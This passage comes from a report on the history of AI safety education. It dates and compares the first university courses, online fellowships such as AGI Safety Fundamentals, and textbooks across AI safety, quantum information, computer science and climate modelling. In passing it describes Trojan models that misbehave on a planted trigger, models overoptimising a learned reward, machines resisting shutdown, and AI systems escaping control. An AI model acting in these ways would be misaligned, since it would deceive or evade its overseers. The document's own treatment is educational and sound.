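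Both courses can still go on the strict count, if a little generously. They were entirely about how to get machines to carry out long calculations, which is one of the things computer science studies, and the bulletin promised special attention to "recently developed calculating equipment". Someone who thinks the field begins with writing programs for a stored-program computer would reject them and wait until at least 1949, when Cambridge's EDSAC first ran. The early lag would then be four years or more instead of one. (The Moore School lectures of summer 1946 dealt with the new electronic machines more directly, but they were a summer school.)

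Whichever date one picks, computing reached the classroom quickly, perhaps because scientists wanted to learn it whether or not they cared about computers. According to the 1951 bulletin, Grosch designed the course for research students in the sciences who had calculations to do, and took his examples from engineering and physics. In 2018, almost the only reason to take a course in AI safety was an interest in AI safety itself.

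### Climate modelling: no clear first course

The first course in climate modelling is hard to date because most of the groups that followed Norman Phillips into the field were in research institutions rather than universities. Yale Mintz's group at the University of California, Los Angeles, was an exception. The first graduate course devoted to climate models could have been taught there, but the year is uncertain, so this report does not give one.

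Dating the first course is no easier under the loose count, because climate modellers could learn most of their trade as meteorologists. A class on numerical weather forecasting in the early 1950s would have taught the same equations and methods for solving them on a grid. If such a class counts, climate modelling had a course almost as soon as it existed. Requiring a class about climate itself moves the date to the late 1950s at the earliest, seven or more years later. The choice depends on whether climate modelling was then a separate subject from forecasting, which historians still dispute.

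| Field | Strict count | Loose count | Lag from early start (years) | Lag from late start (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 2018, Sadigh's seminar at Stanford | 2018, DeChant's course at Columbia | 18 on both counts | 2 on both counts |
| Quantum information | 1997, Preskill's course at Caltech | 1978, Fredkin's course at MIT | 16 strict, −3 loose | 3 strict, −16 loose |
| Computer science | 1946, Eckert's and Grosch's courses at Columbia | 1946, the same | 1 on both counts | −3 on both counts |
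| Climate modelling | No secure date | No secure date | – | – |

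## Short courses, summer schools and online fellowships

Universities offered very few courses in AI safety between 2018 and 2023, so volunteers and charities taught the subject. They mainly used structured curricula of readings or exercises, taught to groups outside degree programmes.

A reading list can contain the same material as the curriculum, but the curriculum puts it in order, so that the week five readings can build on those from week four. It also provides a facilitator, who can explain difficult readings, and a cohort that works at the same pace and notices when somebody stops. Participants can finish the curriculum and say so on a job application, whereas a reading list keeps growing as new papers come out.

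### From a syllabus to a summer school

80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, published an early reading list. Leike (2016), in *AI safety syllabus*, told undergraduates in mathematics and computer science what to study if they wanted to work on AI safety. Most entries are textbooks and lectures on neighbouring subjects, such as machine learning, statistics, game theory and logic. For problems in AI safety itself, he pointed PhD students to four research agendas, including "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". He advised them to get their technical training first and turn to safety in the last year or two. That was sensible advice in August 2016, when there was little else to read, but the syllabus had no teacher, group or finishing point, so it is not included in either count.

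Leike also told readers to look for MIRIx workshops, local meetings on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's research. People were evidently learning in groups by then, and somebody may have taught a short course before the first two clear candidates appeared in 2018.

One candidate is AI Safety Camp, which first met in Gran Canaria from 12 to 22 April 2018. It grew out of a conference the previous November, which Linda Linsefors had attended hoping to find people to do research with. The organisers planned a pilot for twelve in a flat, but about 30 people applied, so they booked a hostel. The twenty who came split into five teams around topics they had proposed themselves, prepared online for about six weeks, and then did research together at the camp. It cost €11,572, or €579 a head, according to AI Safety Camp's *AISC 1*. The camp had a cohort and an end date, but each team chose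 its own reading, there were no teachers, and the organisers said it was not a summer school. It is better described as a short research job, and neither count should include it.

Leaving it out does not change the year, because the first Human-Aligned AI Summer School took place in Prague that August. *Human-Aligned AI Summer School*, a participant's summary, covers about 15 hours of talks. The organisers scheduled a sixth school for July 2026, and *Apply now to Human-Aligned AI Summer School 2026* describes its purpose as teaching approaches more than presenting new results. The Prague school was a series of talks without set readings or exercises, which only partly fits the definition, so it belongs in the loose count, while the strict count starts in 2021.

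Two attempts to teach online failed. The University of Edinburgh began planning a set of online courses in September 2018, under a title somewhat broader than AI safety. The university's *Safe, Secure and Responsible AI MicroMasters* (2019) lists the project as suspended at the planning stage in December 2019.

The other attempt, RAISE, got further. Its founder was a bachelor's student who had 10 to 15 hours a week for it and had heard a prediction in Berkeley that the singularity was 15 years away. *RAISE post-mortem*, the founder's own account, reports that more than 80 people volunteered to write the material, but most did not keep turning up. Once the project started paying people instead, it never had more than two months' money in hand, and raising more took up nearly all the founder's time. After about two years, two funders turned it down. An insider told the founder that the field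 needed better research rather than more of it, and that making it easier to reach the research level would not help.

In November 2021 RAISE's founder added a note to *RAISE post-mortem* explaining that a newer course, AGI Safety Fundamentals, was succeeding because it used existing articles, whereas RAISE had tried to write its own lessons.

### AGI Safety Fundamentals

The newer course began as an attempt to fix the problems of a reading group, which in 2020 was the only regular AI safety activity in Cambridge. The group met to discuss a paper or a blog post. Newcomers could not follow the discussion and did not return. Regulars gained little either, because they kept explaining the same basic ideas. Even people who stayed had large gaps in their knowledge, depending on which weeks they had attended. Outside Cambridge, the usual advice was to read everything on the Alignment Forum, a website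 for AI safety research, or to ask a researcher. But beginners could not tell the important posts from the half-finished ones, and researchers had no time to explain the basics to everybody.

In November 2020 Richard Ngo, then a PhD student at Cambridge, offered to put together a curriculum. The first round ran from January to March 2021 with ten leaders of AI safety groups from around the world. Ngo taught five of them and Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, taught the other five. The organisers wanted to test the material and to train the ten to lead groups of their own.

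For the next round, that summer, the organisers expected about 50 applications and received more than 250. They accepted 168 people and found 28 facilitators. (Ngo's figure was around 150 participants, perhaps because some never started.) Each week for seven weeks, participants read for about two hours and then met online for an hour and a half in groups of about five. They could then spend four weeks on a project. The organisers had ranked everyone by how much they knew about machine learning and AI safety and grouped people with similar backgrounds, which addressed the fault in the reading group.

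The order of the readings mattered too. In the second week participants learned about outer alignment, the difficulty of writing down a reward that captures what the designer wants. The fourth week included one response, reward modelling, in which people judge samples of a system's behaviour, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and the system trains on the predictions. This works only if people can judge the behaviour, so the fifth week's readings extended the method to tasks that nobody can check in one go, by breaking them into smaller ones. For example, a person would struggle to check a summary of a whole book, but can check a summary of a few pages, and then a summary of several summaries. Anyone who started with the fifth week would not see why the tasks needed breaking up.

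About 120 of the 168 participants, or 71%, attended at least three quarters of the discussions. One organiser later compared completion rates of 75–80% with about 20% for large open online courses. The comparison favours AGI Safety Fundamentals a little, because it selected its participants and large open online courses usually admit anyone.

Some people in the field argued that the course was a mistake because anyone serious could learn from the original articles, as they had done themselves. One organiser agreed that people willing to do this probably make good researchers, but said that even they waste a lot of time and may miss the most important articles. Critics also worried that a course about AGI would inspire people to build it before anyone knew how to make it safe. This fear was reasonable in 2021, but much less so after ChatGPT, when AGI was already widely known.

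The organisers set up a non-profit, BlueDot Impact, to run the courses. Its *Who we are* gives the founding date as August 2022. According to its *About us*, it had 400 participants in 2022, trained 900 people in 2023 and 3,500 in 2024, and had passed 10,000 in total by 2026. By then it had 20 staff and had raised $71 million. These are the charity's own figures, and the participant numbers include courses in AI governance and biosecurity, so the number who studied AI safety is smaller.

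The format of these courses has changed less than their scale. BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety* describes a free 30-hour course that students can take over six days or six weeks. They read and write before each session, then discuss the material online for two hours with about eight others and an expert.

### Introduction to ML Safety

On 6 August 2022 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, released a course that Dan Hendrycks had spent eight months preparing. In *Announcing the Introduction to ML Safety Course*, TW123, Dan H and Oliver Z (2022) praised AGI Safety Fundamentals as the best conceptual overview of the field. However, they said that no course had yet introduced empirical research on AI safety (experiments with machine-learning systems) or been "designed as a university course usually is", with lectures, readings and assignments.

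Both statements can be checked against the university classes of 2018. DeChant's course at Columbia had the usual university format four years earlier, though most of its sessions were on other subjects. Sadigh's seminar at Stanford was wholly on AI safety and partly on empirical topics, but it was a series of guest talks, which is a poor way to introduce a subject. TW123 and colleagues were right, as far as the known courses go, that nobody had combined the two, but their statement about the university format was too broad.

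It was also slightly odd, because their own course was still a set of online lectures, readings and exercises that a university could adopt, not yet a university course. Its first students took it in a summer programme outside any degree. By this report's definitions, it became a structured curriculum when somebody first taught it.

The course has seven parts. One borrows from the engineering of cars, planes and other dangerous systems, and students learn to split a risk into the hazard, how much people are exposed to it, and how vulnerable they are. Another covers monitoring, including Trojans, which are models that behave normally until they meet a trigger that an attacker planted in the training data. Students write programs to detect them, partly because a model waiting for its chance to misbehave might look similar. The course covers only research with an experimental side. The lecture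 on reducing a system's tendency to seek power was not ready at the launch because there were so few experiments to describe.

TW123 and colleagues wanted to reach machine-learning researchers who were sceptical that AI might threaten human existence. They thought existing materials assumed too much sympathy for that idea. The first class did not test whether they had succeeded, since 90% of the graduates had already had some contact with effective altruism or AI safety and 66% had read a book on AI safety, according to Thomas Woodside's *ML Safety Scholars Summer 2022 Retrospective*.

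ML Safety Scholars was a ten-week summer programme that paid its students, who were mostly undergraduates. Five weeks covered machine learning and deep learning, and the plan allowed three for safety, but students spent about two on safety because they were still catching up on deep learning. Sixty-three students graduated and 41 dropped out. Some who dropped out had seen the warning that the course would take 30 to 40 hours a week but had assumed it was exaggerated.

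### Training for research

Other programmes take people further than a few weeks of reading. MATS, originally short for Machine Learning for Alignment Theory Scholars, pairs people with experienced researchers and first ran in the winter of 2021–22. ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, teaches the engineering skills that safety research needs. It had run at least four times when Li, JamesH and Fox published *ARENA 4.0 Impact Report*. AI Safety Camp has also continued, and AI Safety Camp (2025) lists the projects from its tenth edition.

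These programmes now form a sequence something like a degree. BlueDot tells students that its technical course will make them stronger candidates for MATS and ARENA. ML4Good (2026), which runs short residential bootcamps, looks for people who have taken a first step, and lists a BlueDot course and a university course as equally good examples. The online course therefore serves as a first-year class, although no university awards a qualification for completing the sequence.

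### The Moore School lectures and the quantum short course

In July and August 1946 the Moore School of Electrical Engineering at the University of Pennsylvania, whose staff had built the ENIAC, taught 28 invited people from 20 organisations how to design electronic computers. According to the University of Manchester's *The 1946 Moore School Lectures*, the school planned the course less than two months before it opened. There were 48 lectures, usually one each morning, with informal discussion in the afternoon. When the visitors asked to hear about the ENIAC, the staff added lectures on it.

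The timing was lucky, because the senior members of the ENIAC team had already begun to scatter. Presper Eckert and John Mauchly, who had led the design, had started their own company, and John von Neumann was back in Princeton working on another machine. All three lectured, so visitors could hear rival designs and several kinds of memory discussed together, most of which nobody had yet built. Reading about it afterwards was a poor substitute. The school recorded the lectures on wire and asked the speakers for manuscripts, but it published the last volumes only in June 1948, and no record exists of six of the final 15 lectures.

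History of Information's *The Moore School Lectures Inspire the Construction of Early Stored-Program Computers* credits the course with spreading the EDVAC's stored-program design to nearly all later computers. That is probably too generous, because von Neumann's reports were also spreading the idea, and Maurice Wilkes had read the first of them before he attended. However, the University of Manchester says that Wilkes had decided by August to build such a machine but had done no significant design work. His EDSAC was running three years later. The lectures probably saved him time on details that a report on the general design could not settle, such as how to check for errors.

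The Moore School course finished just before Columbia's first classes in computing began that autumn. In AI safety the university course came first, with Stanford's seminar four months ahead of the Prague school. In both fields, the short course and the university course began within a year of each other. This is some evidence that both depend on having enough settled material to fill a few weeks of lectures.

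Quantum information looks different, though the dates are less certain. The American Mathematical Society held a two-day short course on quantum computation in Washington on 17–18 January 2000, more than two years after John Preskill first taught the subject at Caltech. Samuel Lomonaco, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, organised it for mathematicians who knew no quantum mechanics. He opened the eight lectures with notation and basic ideas, Peter Shor followed with algorithms, and later speakers covered error correction and the theory of what quantum computers can do efficiently. The course was planned to end with a list of unsolved mathematical problems. Advance registration cost $80, or $35 for students.

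The American Mathematical Society's *Quantum Computation* states that its course was meant to attract mathematicians to the field. Introduction to ML Safety similarly tried to attract machine-learning researchers, whereas AI Safety Camp's organisers wanted only people already convinced that the problem mattered. The society's annual conference began in the same city the day after the course, so many mathematicians from outside the field were nearby. Physicists may well have held earlier schools in the six years after Shor's algorithm, so 2000 is best read as the latest possible date for the field's first short course or school.

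There is no secure date for the first short course or summer school in climate modelling. The US National Center for Atmospheric Research, whose summer colloquia are the obvious place to look, took up modelling only after people had been learning it on the job for years.

The table below gives the first programme in each field. The Moore School and Washington courses consisted of lectures, like the Prague school, so all three are included in the loose count, which is the only count that allows a comparison of the fields.

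| Field | Programme | Year | Lag from early start (years) | Lag from late start (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety (strict) | AGI Safety Fundamentals | 2021 | 21 | 5 |
| AI safety (loose) | Human-Aligned AI Summer School | 2018 | 18 | 2 |
| Quantum information (loose) | American Mathematical Society short course | 2000 or earlier | 19 at most | 6 at most |
| Computer science (loose) | Moore School lectures | 1946 | 1 | −3 |
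| Climate modelling | No secure date | – | – | – |

### Is the online fellowship new?

The online fellowship resembles a summer school in some ways, but has more places. AGI Safety Fundamentals took about 25 hours of reading and discussion in 2021, not counting the project, and the Prague school had about 15 hours of talks. The organisers of the fellowship took its format, and the word "fellowship", from an introductory programme in the effective altruism movement.

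The number of students at the Moore School was limited by the supply of lecturers, most of whom were among the few people who had designed the machines. Anyone not invited had to wait for the printed volumes. Ngo's course could take about six more students for each new facilitator, because Ngo had to choose and order the readings only once, and then anyone who understood them well could lead a group.

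Good facilitators were still scarce in 2022, which held back BlueDot's growth, and it was messaging acquaintances at the last minute to find enough of them. BlueDot now recruits teaching fellows who lead five to ten groups each, and it has automated most of the administration, including evaluating applications.

Universities have long had junior teachers lead discussions of readings that a professor chose. Online fellowships use the same format outside a university. They are free, they can start every month, and their organisers can rewrite them between rounds without asking a department. They also lack a department's checks. BlueDot Impact admits that in 2022 it had no idea whether people were doing the readings or who came to each session.

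A bigger difference is who the students are. The Moore School's visitors came from organisations interested in computers, and several went home to build one. Most students on an online fellowship have no job in AI safety to go back to. The course is partly a way of finding recruits, so it makes sense to ask how many students end up in the field.

### What participants did afterwards

*2022 AI Alignment Course* (BlueDot Impact, 2024), the largest study, follows the 342 people whom BlueDot offered places on its 2022 alignment course. When they applied, 18 of them were working on AI safety. Staff later searched for the alumni online and surveyed them in January 2024, and concluded that 123 were by then working on it more or less full-time. The study's full title gives the rise as 5% to 37%.

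That rise overstates the course's effect, because most of the newcomers already wanted to work in the field. Of the 105 people who had entered it, 85 had said in their applications that they wanted to work on AI safety. The other 20 had shown no such interest, and BlueDot believes that most of them would not be in the field without the course. They make up at most 6% of the 342 students. The course cost about £440 a student, or roughly £7,500 for each of the 20. The real cost per recruit may be higher, because BlueDot credits the course with recruiting only most of the 20, or lower, if some of the 85 also entered the field because of it.

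Nobody knows what participants would have done without the course. The field was growing quickly, so anyone who was interested in 2022 had far more jobs to apply for two years later. Tracing the 108 of the 450 applicants who did not get an offer would give a rough comparison, although they were presumably weaker candidates on average. One reader also objected that working on AI safety is not the same as making AI safer, a limitation that applies to every figure here.

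Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* reached a similar number by a different method. Arb traced 101 people from the fourth to sixth camps and found that 21 had published on AI or AI safety for the first time after the camp. After excluding those with earlier research experience in related fields, Arb judged that eight had plausibly changed direction. It estimated, with 70% confidence, that 5–10% of participants had done so, at a mid-range estimate of $12,000–30,000 per new researcher.

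Their survey was much less reliable. Only 24 people replied, about a tenth of all participants. Four said the camp had been pivotal, which is 17% of those who replied, but only 1.6% of all participants if nobody else would have said the same. The camp's organisers had commissioned the study, and Holton and Yagudin, who wrote it, disclosed that Arb's directors had attended the camp.

MATS has the most impressive figure. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024) reports that 78% of the alumni who answered a 2024 survey said they were working on alignment. But only 72 people answered, or 46% of those from the first four programmes. If none of the others worked on alignment, the share would be about 36%. The true share is probably well above that. However, MATS chooses people who are already close to doing research, and many of them would have become researchers without it.

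## First textbooks

For years, people teaching AI safety had to assign blog posts and research papers because nobody had written a textbook, meaning a book that teaches the field from the beginning. Writing a textbook is harder than starting a course, because an instructor can fill a term with other people's papers, while a textbook writer has to decide which ideas belong together and explain them all in the same terms.

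### Books that are not textbooks

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, edited *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security*, a collection of chapters by different people. Contributors to such a book each decide what background to assume, and later chapters rarely build on earlier ones. A researcher can look things up in it, but a beginner would struggle to learn the subject by reading it in order.

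Books for the general public are easier to follow, but they leave out the technical detail and the exercises. The philosopher Travis LaCroix looked for a textbook while teaching a course on computing and society at Dalhousie University in Canada, and later wrote one. In Durham University's *New book delves into the ethical dilemmas of using AI* (2025), he says the existing material was either too advanced or scattered across journal articles. He adds that most books on alignment are for a general audience, including the two best known, Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* and Brian Christian's *The Alignment Problem*.

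A literature review covers the whole field, but it refers readers to the arguments instead of explaining them. Everitt and colleagues meant their 2018 review as an accessible, up-to-date collection of references. For example, they give a short paragraph to each of several approaches to getting a machine to accept being switched off. Designers can adjust the machine's reward so that it is indifferent to being switched off, or build it to act as if nobody will ever switch it off. They can also leave it uncertain about what people want, so that it treats a person's attempt to switch it off as evidence that being off is better.

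The review gives the reasoning behind the last approach in one sentence and cites the papers. A textbook would show why it works, which takes only a few lines. Suppose the machine does not know the value $U$ that some action has for a person. If it acts, the average result is $E[U]$. If it switches itself off, the result is 0. If it lets the person decide, and the person knows $U$, the action goes ahead only when $U$ is positive, so the average result is $E[\max(U,0)]$. This is never worse than the other two options:

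$$E[\max(U, 0)] \ge \max(E[U],\, 0)$$

If the action is equally likely to be worth 6 or −10, acting gives −2 on average, switching off gives 0 and letting the person decide gives 3. The argument weakens when the person makes mistakes, because the machine may then do better by ignoring the command. Everitt and colleagues note that researchers disagree about whether this is desirable or a flaw.

### Hendrycks's textbook

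The first book that clearly meets the definition is *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* by Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, who had already prepared the Center's online course on machine-learning safety. He wrote the book to bring together scattered knowledge about the risks of AI and make it easier for newcomers to learn. He assumed no background in AI or philosophy and used few formulas. The publisher recommends the book to advanced undergraduates and postgraduates on courses in AI safety, ethics or policy. The book's website has slides, videos, quizzes and discussion questions.

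The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2024) was free to read online before the print edition came out. The print edition seems to have come out at the end of 2024, but its copyright page gives 2025. Hendrycks cites the book as 2024 on its website. Depending on the date used, the lag is therefore 24 or 25 years from the early start and eight or nine from the late start.

The better date is 2024, because the text was complete and public by then, and students were taking a course based on it that summer. The argument for 2025 is that textbooks in the older fields are dated by their printed editions, so counting online publication makes AI safety's lag up to a year shorter by comparison. A year hardly matters in a lag of 24 years, but it would matter a lot in computer science, where the lag from the late start is only two years.

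The book has 494 pages in three parts. The first part (114 pages) explains how modern AI works and describes four sources of catastrophe: people who use AI to do harm, races between companies or countries, accidents in careless organisations, and AI systems that escape control. The second part (166 pages) covers safety, and the third (214 pages) covers ethics and society.

Much of the material on safety comes from engineering. For example, engineers measure reliability in "nines". A system that works with probability $p$ has

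$$k = -\log_{10}(1-p)$$

nines, so 99% reliability is two nines and 99.9% is three. Each extra nine means a tenth as many failures. The book also covers fault trees, which trace an accident back through the combinations of faults that could cause it, and the "Swiss cheese" model, in which an accident happens only when the holes in several layers of defence line up.

The longest chapter, at 84 pages, uses game theory to explain collective action. Its central example is the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two companies can each take their time over safety or rush. Each does better by rushing, whatever the other does, because it either gains a lead or avoids falling behind. So both rush, although both would prefer that neither did. Economists and political scientists have used this model for decades, and Hendrycks deliberately chose "time-tested" frameworks like it.

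The chapter on making a single AI system safe has 61 pages, about an eighth of the book. Alignment takes up 19 of them and techniques for controlling AI systems about two. Most of what the book presents as settled therefore comes from other fields, and the book has much less to teach about the central problem of AI safety. Hendrycks warns that research on AI risk is too new for a definitive guide. He also leaves out many present harms, such as misinformation and loss of privacy, because he thinks others have covered them well.

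Boaz Barak, who teaches the Harvard course, recommends Hendrycks's book on its opening page as the most comprehensive exposition of the case that AI raises catastrophic risks, and says it is worth reading even for people who disagree with some of the arguments. That last comment would be unusual for a programming textbook, but experts still dispute part of what Hendrycks teaches.

The best evidence that people have taught from the book comes from the Center for AI Safety, which promotes it. The center's first online course ran from July to October 2024, with nine weeks of small-group discussion and then a four-week project, at about five hours a week. The center ran further groups in the spring and summer of 2025. Smith (2025), a manager at the center, reported more than 500 students so far in a mailing-list message, *AI Safety & Society Textbook*. That figure covers students on the center's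 own structured curriculum, so it doesn't show how many university instructors have chosen the book.

### Two earlier claimants

In April 2023 Springer published *Machine Learning Safety* (Huang, Jin and Ruan, 2023), a 321-page book whose title resembles the field's name. It teaches readers to find adversarial examples, to prove that a trained model is not vulnerable to them, and to train a model on successful attacks so that it learns to resist them. The publisher says readers gain "hands-on practical skills" as well as knowledge.

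This book belongs on the loose count, mainly because it covers only part of the field. Its subject is close to what Everitt and colleagues call security, one of their seven clusters of problems. The publisher also does not describe it as a textbook. But someone who counts Sadigh's 2018 Stanford seminar as a course in the field might reasonably count this as a textbook, which would move the strict date a year earlier, to 2023.

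The other candidate for first AI safety textbook was still being written in 2023, when students at ML4Good's bootcamps in France and Germany read chapters of it. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, Markov Grey and Jeanne Salle were writing it, and when they later applied for funding through Manifund, a website where people raise money for projects, they estimated that the book was about half finished. It grew out of the Turing Seminar, a course for credit at two French universities, and the seminar's syllabus had borrowed from AGI Safety Fundamentals.

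The application explains why they thought a list of readings was not enough. A single link on a syllabus often meant much more than one reading, because the post relied on other posts, which relied on still others. Writers also used different names for closely related things, such as "specification gaming", "reward hacking" and "proxy gaming", and students could not tell whether the difference mattered. In the groups Grey had attended, half the participants had typically dropped out by the fourth week. That is much worse than the completion rates BlueDot's organisers reported, perhaps because some of his groups were independent.

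The draft contains only half the book, so it also counts as a textbook for 2023 only under the looser definition. A textbook in a language other than English could be earlier than either.

### Later books and what they take for granted

The French draft became the *AI Safety Atlas* (Grey, Segerie and colleagues, 2024), a free online book with nine chapters. Four cover capabilities, risks, strategies and governance. The other five are more technical, and include one on evaluations, which test what an AI system can do and how it tends to behave, and one on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. Hendrycks covers most of those technical subjects in one chapter, on single AI systems.

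Manifund's *AI Safety Atlas*, a later funding application, reports that more than 400 students had used the book within six months. *Impact*, a page by the book's publisher, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), puts the total at over 1,000. These are the publisher's own counts, but they include about 100 students a year at the two French universities and 30 to 50 in each group at the University of British Columbia. There is therefore better evidence that universities use the Atlas than that they use Hendrycks's book, though the Atlas's own writers taught some of the French classes.

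The Atlas sorts AI risks into misuse by people, unintended failures of AI systems, and disruption of larger systems such as the economy, and it treats this classification as fairly settled. It is much less confident about solutions. The chapter on specification presents each method for telling a system what people want together with its limits, and the chapter on interpretability says current techniques face "significant limitations". In a draft of the chapter on strategies, Charbel-Raphaël wrote that we still don't know how to make AI development generally safe. *AI Safety Strategies Landscape*, another posting of that draft, warns that new insights could challenge many of the textbook's high-level considerations.

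AI safety also changes so quickly that a textbook is hard to keep up to date. The Atlas team estimated that a proper update would take at least 20 hours per section, with three to five sections in each chapter. The team had trouble keeping up with new papers and began using AI tools to analyse hundreds of sources at once.

LaCroix's textbook, *Artificial Intelligence and the Value Alignment Problem*, came out in March 2025. Its publisher describes it as suitable for undergraduates from either the humanities or the sciences. Economists study what happens when one party (the principal) delegates a task to another (the agent), as when a client hires a lawyer. LaCroix argues that value alignment is a problem of this kind, with a person as the principal and an AI system as the agent. Things can go wrong because the system's objective is a poor substitute for what the person wanted, because the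 person lacks information about the system, or because several people are involved and want different things.

This definition makes bias, privacy and opaque algorithms part of alignment. The book covers superintelligence, the idea DeChant's students at Columbia started with, in an appendix. *Travis LaCroix's Artificial Intelligence and the Value Alignment Problem* (Nyrup 2026) is a review by a philosopher who teaches ethics to computer science students. He recommends the book warmly but doubts parts of the definition. In economics the agent usually knows more about itself than the principal does, whereas an AI system may have no information about itself at all. LaCroix also includes harm to people who never delegated anything. Nyrup imagines a child killed in a mine that supplies minerals for microchips, and asks what that injustice has to do with delegating a task.

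Nyrup would probably assign a selection of the later chapters only with the one in which LaCroix redefines the problem, or at least with some class time on that project. Students therefore learn one philosopher's theory along with the subject, and LaCroix acknowledges this, calling the book the first word on the subject rather than the last. The book belongs on the loose count for AI safety, which LaCroix treats as one of several approaches with limitations.

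*Normative Ethics, Artificial Intelligence, and Value Alignment* (2026), a Springer book for advanced students and researchers, uses theories of ethics to specify the values that an AI system should have, then provides techniques for training language models to follow them. According to Nyrup, LaCroix thinks alignment is a fundamentally social problem, not a purely normative or technical one. The two books, published about a year apart, therefore take nearly opposite views of what sort of problem alignment is. Textbooks in neighbouring fields also spend time on definitions. In *Trustworthy AI*, Dignum, Aler Tubella and colleagues (2026) set out to distinguish trustworthy AI from responsible AI, ethics and governance.

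The book with the most settled material covers a single method. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, teaches the technique that companies used to turn raw language models into helpful assistants such as ChatGPT. It is a form of the reward modelling that AGI Safety Fundamentals taught in its fourth week, applied to a model that has already learned to follow instructions. People compare pairs of answers, and the reward model gives each answer a score $r$. Its prediction of the probability that people prefer answer $A$ to answer $B$ is

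$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}}$$

Training adjusts the scores until the model's predictions fit people's actual choices as closely as possible. The language model then trains on the scores.

A reader with some mathematics can carry out this recipe and see the result, but Lambert warns that best practices for training reward models are not "strongly established". The score only approximates what people want, so a model that trains on it for too long can score better while its answers get worse. Lambert's main remedy is to penalise the model for drifting too far from its starting point. He spends about one page out of more than 200 on misalignment. He assumes the goal is a useful language model, so the book teaches a tool that AI safety researchers use and belongs only in the loose count.

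A publication date also means less than it used to, because a book can keep changing under the same title. Lambert's book first appeared online in April 2025. Lambert described it that June as digital only for now, and there is an edition dated 11 September 2026.

### Computer science: 1951

In 1950 Maurice Wilkes, David Wheeler and Stanley Gill issued a report on how to write programs for the EDSAC, a computer that had started running at Cambridge the year before. They made fewer than 100 copies, for private distribution. In 1951 the American publisher Addison-Wesley published it in hardcover as *The Preparation of Programs for an Electronic Digital Computer*. History of Information's *Wilkes, Wheeler & Gill Create the First Treatise on Software* calls this the first conventionally published book on software.

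The book taught readers to build programs out of subroutines that other people had already written and tested, which saved time and avoided errors. A physicist who needed cosines could take a routine for them from the Cambridge library and concentrate on the physics. The book also described assemblers, which put the pieces of a program together in a form the machine could run. Readers could check whether they had learned the method by running a program.

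The book covers only programming, mostly on one machine, and doesn't teach the theory of computation or hardware design. *Machine Learning Safety* is on the loose count because it covers only part of its field, so consistency might require putting this book there too. It stays on the strict count because in 1951 programming was nearly all of the subject that a newcomer without a laboratory could take up, whereas by 2023 AI safety had several well-known branches that Huang and colleagues did not set out to teach. This judgement favours computer science, whose strict date would otherwise be years later.

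The next candidate, Daniel McCracken's *Digital Computer Programming* (1957), does not help because it was also about programming. In *Early Programming Books*, a question to a mailing list, Birkel (2021) names only these two programming books up to 1957 and asks whether there were others, which is weak evidence of a gap between them. Birkel sensibly leaves out the published Moore School lectures and several volumes of conference papers from 1947 to 1953, because they were collections and mainly about hardware. For a similar reason, Yampolskiy's collection does not count as an AI safety textbook.

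According to History of Information, the first edition of the 1951 book took six years to sell out, so the second edition appeared in 1957, the same year as McCracken's book. Few people had access to a computer in the early 1950s. Wilkes and his colleagues wrote the book anyway because EDSAC users needed instructions, which suggests that a field can get a textbook long before there is much of a market for it.

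Under a loose definition, the first computer science textbook was the 1950 report. John von Neumann and Herman Goldstine's 1947 and 1948 reports on planning and coding could make the date earlier, but nobody turned them into a textbook.

### Quantum information: about 2000

The standard textbook in quantum information is probably *Quantum Computation and Quantum Information*, by Michael Nielsen and Isaac Chuang. It was published in about 2000, roughly 19 years after Feynman's talk and six after Shor's algorithm. A few books from the late 1990s may count as earlier textbooks, depending on how much of the field they teach from the beginning, but counting one would shorten the lags by only a year or two. Before any of these books came out, students could already use John Preskill's lecture notes online.

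Nielsen and Chuang start with the quantum mechanics and computer science that a newcomer needs, then cover algorithms, error correction and sending information through noisy channels. Nobody had built a useful quantum computer at the time, but Shor's algorithm and the error-correcting codes rest on mathematical proofs that a student could check on paper. This weakens the excuse that AI safety lacks settled methods because the most dangerous systems don't exist yet. Quantum information researchers had no large machines either, but they had agreed on an exact mathematical description of one, while AI safety has no such description of a very capable AI.

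### Climate modelling: 1986

*An introduction to three-dimensional climate modeling* (Washington and Parkinson, 1986) is the earliest textbook on climate models that is easy to date. It came 36 years after the first computerised weather forecasts and 30 years after Norman Phillips's model. Warren Washington worked at the US National Center for Atmospheric Research and Claire Parkinson at NASA.

Their book starts with the equations for the atmosphere, oceans and sea ice, and then explains how to solve them on a computer. One method, finite differences, replaces a smooth slope with the difference between neighbouring points on a grid. If the points are $\Delta x$ apart, the rate at which temperature $T$ changes at point $i$ is approximately

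$$\frac{\partial T}{\partial x} \approx \frac{T_{i+1} - T_{i-1}}{2\,\Delta x}$$

The spectral method represents the whole temperature field as a sum of waves, whose slopes are easy to compute exactly. Washington and Parkinson compared simulated winds, rainfall, ocean currents and sea ice with observations. They also described what happened in the models when the Sun's output or the amount of carbon dioxide changed.

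The models also contain parts that nobody can derive from first principles. For example, clouds are smaller than a grid box, so modellers estimate their effects from average conditions in the box. von Storch (2005), in *Review of An Introduction to Three-Dimensional Climate Modeling*, calls this a "mysterious art". The second edition, which he reviewed, ends with a detailed call for better models. So climate modelling had open problems in its textbook too, but students could compare a model's results with the real climate.

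The loose count for climate modelling should include textbooks on numerical weather prediction. Meteorologists had such books well before 1986, but the year of the first is uncertain. Lewis Fry Richardson's 1922 book should not count, because it proposed a new method rather than teaching an established one.

The reason for the 30-year wait is not documented. Hans von Storch, who assigned the first edition to his PhD students for almost two decades, does not explain it, but he says that curiosity drove most climate research in the 1980s and that the idea of human-caused climate change was only just emerging. There may have been few newcomers from outside meteorology, and people in the field could learn from forecasting textbooks and colleagues. Unlike the EDSAC, climate models also had few users outside the groups that built them. These are guesses, but they fit von Storch's remark that students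 and people entering from other fields needed the second edition even more urgently than the first.

### Dates and contents

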